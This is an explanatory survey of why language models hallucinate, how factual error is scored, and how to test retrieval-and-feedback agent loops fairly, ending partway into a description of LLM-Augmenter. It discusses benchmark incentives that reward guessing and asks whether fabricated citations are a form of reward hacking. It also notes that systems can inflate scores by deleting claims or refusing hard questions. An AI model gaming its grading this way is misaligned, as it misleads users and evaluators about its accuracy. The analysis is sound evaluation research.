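# Hallucination in language models, and whether external knowledge and automated feedback reduce it in agent loops

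## What hallucination is and why language models do it

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by anything available to the model. Examples include invented court cases, references to nonexistent articles, and wrong dates stated confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Developers now often put the model inside a program that looks up evidence, drafts an answer, checks it and revises it. How much such a program can help depends partly on why models hallucinate.

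### Factual error and groundedness

The definition combines two faults that often occur separately. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whatever evidence the model had. An ungrounded statement is one that the supplied or cited evidence does not support. Suppose a program gives a model a short page that reads: "Gold has the chemical symbol Au and the atomic number 78." The correct atomic number is 79.

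| The model's statement | True? | Grounded in the page? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The symbol for gold is Au. | Yes | Yes |
| Gold melts at about 1,064 °C. | Yes | No |
| The atomic number of gold is 78. | No | Yes |
| Gold rusts in damp air. | No | No |

A check against the page will pass the wrong atomic number and flag the correct melting point. The model may have learned the melting point in training or guessed it correctly, and the page can't show which. Researchers use the term "hallucination" more loosely than this. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts logical contradictions, and many researchers separate "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the world.

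### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

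Next-word prediction does not label continuations as true or false. "Paris" gets a high probability after "The capital of France is" because the training text repeats that pattern many times. The model also has to produce a probability distribution over continuations after "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and sampling from it returns a date. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone.

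Retrieval gives the model a second source of information besides its weights. A program turns the question into a search, fetches documents or database records, and puts them in the model's input before the question. The weights don't change, but the answer may now be in the text the model continues.

In an agent loop, the model acts, sees the result and acts again until a stopping rule ends the run. For the birthday question, the model might issue a search, read two pages and draft a date. A checker then compares the draft with the pages. The checker can be a rule, a trained classifier, a search procedure or another model. If neither page gives the date, the program sends the model a message saying so. This message is automated feedback, and the model can respond by searching again, changing the answer or abstaining, which means saying "I don't know".

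### Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

The most discussed explanation of hallucination comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then all at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The first half of their explanation concerns base models and assumes that the training text contains no errors. Falsehoods in the training data would make hallucination worse.

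Start with a task that looks easier than writing: given a candidate text, say whether it is valid. The test items are half valid texts, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half errors, drawn uniformly from all the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. Accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove, for any base model:

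**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ**

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is how often the classifier built from the model is wrong about whether a text is valid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, so |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the texts that the model puts above the threshold, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability the real text distribution gives them.

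The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and so generates it at least that often. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which is where the factor of two comes from. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model gives them very little probability. A calibrated model must still place the right total probability below the threshold, so when valid texts receive almost none of it, the rest goes to errors.

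A made-up example shows how the version of the theorem for questions and answers works. Suppose 1,000 people's birthdays appear equally often in the world's text, but the training sample contains only 800 of them. The model learns those 800 and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days for the other 200. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. For those 200 people, every date, including the right one, has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects a fifth of the valid half of the test and misclassifies 10% overall. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is 2 × 10% − 0.5% = 19.5%. The model's real error rate is 19.9%, because it sometimes guesses the right date.

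If the same model instead outputs "I don't know" for the 200, its error rate drops to zero. The inequality still holds because δ rises to 20%. The model now puts all of its probability above the threshold, while the text distribution puts only 80% there. Under the theorem, then, a model can avoid errors only through better classification or miscalibration. Pretraining tends to reduce miscalibration because, as Kalai and colleagues show, whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its score on next-word prediction.

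### Facts that appear once

In the example, the share of birthdays missing from the sample was given. For real training data nobody knows this share, but it can be estimated with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The fraction of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) used this estimate to bound hallucination, and the later work extends it to prompts and abstentions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors fall mainly on the facts missing from the data, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how common those are.

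The 20% lower bound is approximate because the full theorem subtracts 2/364, δ and a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the lower bound is 18% for a hundred million examples and less than 8% for one million.

The result also applies only to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a pattern. It predicts nothing about country capitals, which appear very often in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain some familiar failures. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though published references usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The result doesn't explain letter-counting errors either. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK",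 which has one, partly because it processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between once-seen facts and hallucination. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records whose repetition they controlled. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned four small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on synthetic biographies. In one of them, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by roughly 40%, a trade-off between calibration and hallucination that the theorem predicts. These models are tiny by current standards. The listed reviewers, "A.K.,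 OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", also match the initials and affiliations of the two people whose theorem the paper tested.

### Why the guessing survives post-training

Post-training teaches models to abstain to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, limit how far this goes. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

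Their clearest illustration uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and two OpenAI models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Wrong answers and accuracy both fell in all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropping from 71% to 61%. A team that chooses its models by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

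This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in deployed models it causes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that the original analysis never separates the incentive from lack of knowledge by experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions and twelve versions of open models, taken before and after various stages of post-training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models. However, the rise was not greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted in a preregistered plan. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same numbers, since a model that has learned to comply will supply citations when a user asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".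 Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrication.

### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though headlines about their work tend to call it unavoidable. Their counterexample is a program with a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and although it is badly calibrated as a model of text, that doesn't harm its users.

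The paper states that its analysis also covers systems with search and retrieval. The inequality holds for these systems, but it puts a substantial lower bound on the hallucination rate only when valid and invalid answers are hard to tell apart. Once a page with the right birthday is in the input, telling them apart is easy, so the misclassification rate drops and the lower bound drops with it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a system able to look things up, or to abstain, must hallucinate. The point about grading still applies, because an accuracy benchmark rewards guessing even when a search finds nothing.

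*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims, on separate and much more general grounds, that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function and hallucination as any mismatch with a "ground truth" function. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then build a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, the second model's on the second, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many.

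The impossibility proof is mathematically sound but has little bearing on practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, observe that an infinite set of questions can have a probability as close to zero as one likes. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the chance of hitting a question that causes hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. The amount of data needed could be enormous, so their result doesn't guarantee that real models will rarely hallucinate. It does show that real hallucinations need an explanation other than the impossibility proof. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge about the ground truth, which are the systems of interest here, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination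 is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) likewise does not count "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

But never being wrong limits what a model can generate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies idealised generators that may err at a fixed rate, and proves that a higher permitted rate lets them handle collections of languages that no generator could handle at a lower one. The program with the table and the calculator never errs, but it gives up all of this extra range.

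### The objection from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account outright. They argue that a transformer captures only associations between tokens, not facts about the world, and that it fills gaps in sparse training text with whatever is coherent. They say no reward could teach it when to abstain, because it has no internal means of withholding an answer and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is. Only an outside validator, in their view, can make it abstain when it should. As evidence, they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", which checks each claim against a structured body of facts and forces an abstention if the claim fails. They report that it let no false answers through.

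In both accounts, base models fill gaps with plausible text, though the statistical argument doesn't depend on the transformer. They differ on whether a model's abstentions can track its errors. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on every SimpleQA question, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, the model was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had been declining, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call abstention another learned pattern. Perhaps it is, but it picks out the likely errors fairly well, and their argument requires that it can't. The oracle's perfect record shows that outside checking works where there is a reliable body of facts to check against, but not that other methods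 fail.

### Missing knowledge or misapplied knowledge

All of this assumes that the typical hallucination comes from a gap in what the model has learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested that assumption against another explanation, that the model has the relevant facts but a stronger association leads it to the wrong answer. They wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, plus one decisive fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names without searching. Separately, the researchers asked it about the decisive fact for each candidate.

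Across eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even though the model knew the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning time chose wrongly on 23.9% of the questions, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. No configuration got both separate questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so the models were not simply drifting toward the more famous name.

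Then the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt. Six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So supplying the facts helped even when the model already had them, presumably because it no longer had to recall and weigh them in the same step.

Retrieval does not always help. A second set of 500 everyday questions already contained the decisive detail, so there was no missing fact for retrieval to supply, yet error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. The paper's motivating example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.

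Hu and colleagues note that they observed only the models' answers, not their inner workings, and could not measure how often the relevant associations occurred in the training data. The questions also forced a choice between two options, so the study provides little evidence about open-ended invention or failures to abstain. The findings don't refute the statistical account, which already allowed for errors that come from a poor model, but they do make "the model never learned it" too simple as a general diagnosis.

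### Two remedies

Retrieval supplies a fact before the model answers, which can help if the model lacks the fact or has it but fails to use it. A second remedy is to check the answer afterward and have the model revise it or abstain if the checker finds a false statement. Results on the scientist questions suggest that the second remedy may need outside evidence as much as the first. Hu and colleagues ran several error detectors on a small Llama model's answers and measured how often each ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, where chance is 50%. Detectors that used only the model's own signals, such as its internal activations or disagreement between repeated answers, scored between 53% and 66%. A checker that could read both profiles scored 98.7%. An agent loop usually applies both remedies together, so a better final answer does not by itself show which of them improved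 it.

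## How to measure factual error and compare systems fairly

To find out whether retrieval or feedback improved an answer, a tester needs a way to count errors and a comparison that changes one part of the loop at a time. But a system can improve on most error scores by declining hard questions or writing less, without getting better at telling true from false.

### Short answers

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. It suits questions with one short answer, but even there it loses information. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of hard factual questions in which a grading model sorts answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. The grader marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0"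 as incorrect, and an answer that admits uncertainty as not attempted, whereas accuracy counts all three as the same failure.

This is how o4-mini could rank above GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA despite giving far more wrong answers. If testers publish all four counts, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography may contain fifty facts, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't much use. In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues split each text into atomic claims, short statements that can each be true or false, and checked them against Wikipedia. A text's score is the fraction of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators found support for 58% of the claims in biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. An automated version, in which a model retrieves Wikipedia passages and judges the claims against them, came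 within about two percentage points of the human scores.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. Its checker, SAFE, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops claims irrelevant to the question, runs several searches and decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web.

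The scores are out of date because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. Researchers still split answers into claims, however, and the main weakness of this method remains that a system can raise its precision, the share of stated claims that are true, by deleting claims. Suppose a draft makes 20 claims, of which 14 are true, so its precision is 70%. A cautious revision keeps ten claims, nine of them true, and scores 90%. The revision has removed five false claims, but also five true ones. FActScore also leaves out prompts that the model declines, so a system can raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people.

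Wei and colleagues tried to correct for this with a score called F1@K, where K is the number of true claims a reader is assumed to want. Recall is the number of true claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1, and the score combines the two:

**F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

With K set to 14, the 20-claim draft scores 0.82 and the revision 0.75, so the revision made the answer worse. With K set to 9, the draft still scores 0.82 but the revision scores 0.95. Whether the deletions helped depends on how much the reader wanted to know, which no formula can determine. F1@K also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong middle initial.

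### Word overlap

Splitting a response into claims and checking each one takes a lot of work. Knowledge F1 (KF1), which counts the words that a response shares with a piece of evidence, takes less work. LLM-Augmenter, a 2023 system that combined retrieval with automated feedback, used KF1.

**KF1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the evidence)**

If the evidence is the sentence "Gold has the chemical symbol Au and the atomic number 79", it has 11 words, counting 79 as a word. A response that copies the sentence but changes 79 to 78 shares ten words with it and has a KF1 of 20/22, or 0.91. The response "It is 79" shares one word and scores 2/14, or 0.14. The false response scores more than six times as high as the true one. A rise in KF1 after retrieval is decent evidence that the model used the documents, but it doesn't show that the answer is true.

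### What a wrong answer should cost

Claim counts and word overlap don't determine when a system should stay silent. For that, a tester has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores minus t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

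**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)**

The denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t, and abstain otherwise.

When the threshold t is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing is always the better strategy, as on an ordinary accuracy benchmark. The penalty rises to 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. A threshold of 0 is about right for a pub quiz. For questions about drug interactions, one wrong answer might well outweigh nine correct ones, so a threshold of 90% or higher may be appropriate.

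A model can apply this rule when the question states the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but the rule works only if the model's confidence is reasonably accurate. Suppose the penalty is 3 and a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are correct. It will give all of them, since 90% is above the threshold, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

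### Reading two scores from AA-Omniscience

The benchmark by Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a penalty of 1. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A question-writing agent drafted them from authoritative sources, and the company tested the drafts on leading models to make sure they were hard. The models get no search tool, so the benchmark measures the knowledge stored in their parameters and their willingness to abstain. To find out what a loop adds, a tester can run it on the same questions. Other benchmarks allow search from the start, such as HalluHard, which asks for cited answers over several turns.

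The benchmark has two main scores besides accuracy:

- Net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable got about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, was about 12/21, or 57%. Because both published scores are rounded and the denominator is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

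Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%, but the gap between it and Fable is smaller when measured in wrong answers. Fable gave about 12 per 100 questions and Carbon fewer than five. Carbon also answered fewer questions correctly. Fable configurations took the top three places on net score, the lowest of them with 64, so Carbon can't have scored above that. With a 4% hallucination rate, it therefore answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly and gave a partial answer or none to at least 32 in 100.

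The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't produce the correct one. Fable usually does, and Carbon almost never does. The rate doesn't measure how often a user will receive a false answer, because that also depends on how often the model lacks the correct one. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Of the real models, the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

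A hallucination rate can rise while wrong answers become rarer. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led the first version of the benchmark with 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8, which means about 31 wrong answers in 100 and a hallucination rate of a little under 50%. A year later, Fable gave far fewer wrong answers but had a higher hallucination rate, because it answered so many more questions correctly that few were left in the denominator, which excludes correct answers. The question sets differ, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger. Retrieval could have the same effect in an agent loop, turning most abstentions into correct answers and leaving a few questions on which the model guesses. A tester who looked only at the hallucination rate would conclude that retrieval had made the system worse.

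Which model is better depends on the penalty. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 2 wrongly, which is possible for Carbon given its hallucination rate and ranking.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Model with 50 correct, 2 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

Fable is clearly ahead at a penalty of 1, the two models are about level at 3, and at 9 Fable would score higher by abstaining on every question. The table's comparisons hold only if neither model changes its behaviour with the penalty, and Fable might abstain more if the question stated a penalty of 9. The prompt, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, tells models to answer only if they are confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure follows that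 instruction but gets a lower net score at a penalty of 1, because any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right raises the expected score.

Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions, and developers might train on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign so far that they have.

### Running the same question more than once

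These scores usually come from a single run through the questions. Jackson and colleagues defend this practice for their benchmark because ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical net scores. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports a similar result from five runs per condition, with the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeding 0.6 percentage points. But individual answers can change between runs even when the average barely moves, because over thousands of questions, the answers that flip from right to wrong roughly cancel those that flip the other way.

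*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, measured the unsteadiness directly. It tested 18 models six times each on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four close variants. The main reliability score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers all right, four on each task in a family. This is strict, because if a model gets a task right five times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

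| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Astra and Opus differ by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. The gap widens mostly because small error rates compound over 16 attempts. But if each of Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would have passed only about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on particular tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed all six times and half from tasks that it sometimes got right.

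In an agent loop, asking the model again and taking a vote can correct errors it makes only some of the time. Voting can't do much about an error the model makes every time, but outside evidence might.

The exam's percentages aren't hallucination rates, because it mostly tests perception and simple procedures rather than recall of facts, and the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. *CausalDS* (2026), which gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 data-science tasks, doesn't measure hallucination rates either. Repetition hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's success rate, but a single run made GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B look more reliable than they were. A reliability gap measured on one model evidently can't be assumed to hold for another.

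There is less evidence on repeated factual questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but the charity found "a handful" of clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. Outdated information and rules that apply in only one part of the UK also caused problems. The sample of 22 questions is too small to show how common these failures are.

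Results can also vary with the date of the test, because the service behind a model's name may change. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, includes a test of two Anthropic models, run in May and again in September 2026 with the same model names, prompt, questions and random seed. One model led by 0.3 percentage points in May, and the other led by the same margin in September. A developer who tests the old version of a loop in May and the new one in September could easily mistake this drift for an improvement in the loop.

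### How quickly findings go out of date

Over a year or more, newer models replace the ones tested, and many findings stop being true. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of the effect against the models' release dates, and they called the finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

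The finding that language models invent references is among those that have expired. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some of the other models still did. Hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages had decreased but not disappeared. Findings are classed as expired based on the trend line, so they can still be true of individual models.

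*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. This is compatible with the Stanford result, despite the apparent conflict. The Stanford result measures the newest models on one set of prompts, whereas people writing papers in 2025 used models from that year or earlier, and not always the best ones. The number of hallucinated citations in print also depends on how many people use the tools and how many check the output, so the total can rise while the rate per request falls.

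Published evaluations tend to lag behind current models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the evaluation appeared online. Queen and Zou report that most of their 50 findings had faded or failed within 15 months of publication. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on their work, cites an April 2026 paper that reported doctoral students outperforming generative AI on certain exam questions but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

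The same caution applies to results about agent loops. If retrieval or feedback removed a third of a 2023 model's errors, that is evidence that the mechanism can work, but only weak evidence of how much it would help a model that already makes far fewer errors.

### A test protocol for a loop

A fair test needs at least four versions of the system: one without retrieval, one with retrieval alone, one with retrieval and feedback, and one that uses as much computation as the feedback version but receives no feedback.

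| Version | What the model does | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | Answers once from its weights | | |
| Retrieval alone | Reads the documents and answers once | No retrieval | The evidence |
| Retrieval with resampling | Reads the same documents, answers several times and takes a vote | Retrieval alone | Extra computation |
| Retrieval with feedback | Reads the same documents, drafts, receives the checker's messages and revises | Retrieval with resampling | The feedback |

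Without the resampling version, the tester would credit feedback with any gain that extra computation alone would have produced. These gains can be large. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of task families with all 16 answers correct rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, without search or a checker. The tester should add up all the computation the loop uses, including the checker's calls, and give the resampling version the same amount. For short answers, that version can take a majority vote and abstain if no answer wins. For long ones, it can pick the draft whose claims recur most often in the other drafts.

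If the checker's message prompts the model to search again, the feedback version gets more evidence as well as more advice, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of feedback. Giving all three retrieval versions the same fixed set of documents solves this, but it also prevents the repeat searches that a real loop makes. It is therefore worth running a second comparison in which every version can search, with the same search budget.

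#### The judge

The judge that scores the final answers must be separate from the checker inside the loop. If the drafts contain 100 false claims and the model removes the 80 that the checker catches, the same checker will then report no errors, although 20 remain. Its score was bound to reach 100%, because the loop kept revising until the checker found no more errors. This score therefore doesn't measure how well the checker performs inside the loop.

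Using a different model built on the same base as the judge isn't much safer than having a model judge its own output. Queen and Zou found that model judges' tendency to prefer their own output has grown stronger. The judge should therefore come from another developer and shouldn't know which version produced an answer. It also needs independent evidence, because a judge that reads only the loop's documents measures whether an answer is grounded in them, not whether it is true.

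People should then grade a sample of the judge's decisions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, and a second model, Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed the ones it marked wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right. The review didn't cover answers the judge had accepted, so it couldn't find wrong answers that had been marked right. Those mistakes matter most in a test of hallucination, so the human sample should include plenty of accepted answers.

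#### Abstentions and deletions

For short questions, the tester should report how many each version answered correctly, partially correctly, wrongly or not at all, along with its net score at two or three penalty levels. Safety-filter refusals and timeouts should be counted separately, because neither reflects uncertainty about the answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of attempts, but this lowered its reliability score by 4.4 points.

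For long answers, the tester should match the claims in the first draft with those in the final text and record how many the loop kept, corrected, deleted or added, and how many in each group were true. A loop that corrects ten false claims can end with the same precision as one that deletes them, even though its answer contains ten more true claims.

#### Sample size and intervals

Every version should answer the same questions in the same period, ideally in random order, so that drift in the models or in the search results affects all of them alike. Using the same questions also makes the comparison much sharper. Suppose 500 questions give these results:

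| | Feedback version right | Feedback version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Resampling version right** | 385 | 15 |
| **Resampling version wrong** | 40 | 60 |

("Right" here includes abstentions, so the table counts only false answers.) Resampling gives false answers to 100 questions, or 20%, and feedback to 75, or 15%. The difference is 5 percentage points. Only the 55 questions on which the versions differ bear on its size. If b is the 40 questions that feedback fixed, c the 15 that it broke and n the 500 in the test, the standard error of the difference is:

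**√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(55 − 1.25) / 500 = 1.5 percentage points**

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 2.1 to 7.9 points. Treating the two versions as if they had answered different sets of questions would widen it to between 0.3 and 9.7. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −1.4 to 11.4 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that feedback had no effect or did slight harm. The results should also report the 15 newly broken answers, because the 5-point difference doesn't show them.

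The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Claims from the same answer usually aren't, since one misread page can produce six false claims. Kelly and colleagues faced this problem with their task families and used a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and then recomputes the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the confidence interval. For a loop that writes long answers, the unit to draw is a question with all its claims from every repeat run. Five runs on 500 questions show how steady the system is on those questions, but the sample size is still 500.

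## LLM-Augmenter, a 2023 system that combined retrieval with automated feedback

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, researchers at Microsoft described LLM-Augmenter, a program that gave ChatGPT retrieved evidence, scored its drafts and sent the weak ones back for revision. *Check your facts and try again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) states that the program "significantly reduces ChatGPT's hallucinations" without making the responses less fluent or informative. This is an early statement of the claim that external knowledge and automated feedback together make a language model more truthful. The paper gives results with and without feedback, so a reader can estimate how much retrieval and feedback each contributed to the scores, but it is harder to tell whether the scores measure hallucination.

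### One question through the system

LLM-Augmenter adds a set of modules around ChatGPT without changing its weights, treating the model as a black box that turns a prompt into text. Peng and colleagues illustrate the modules with a question about a soccer player who joined the Los Angeles Galaxy in 2013. The question identifies him by the number of international titles his previous club had won.

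The question goes into the working memory, which holds the conversation so far and any evidence, drafts, scores and feedback. A policy module reads the working memory and chooses whether to fetch evidence, ask ChatGPT for a draft, or send a draft to the user. For this question, it fetches evidence first.

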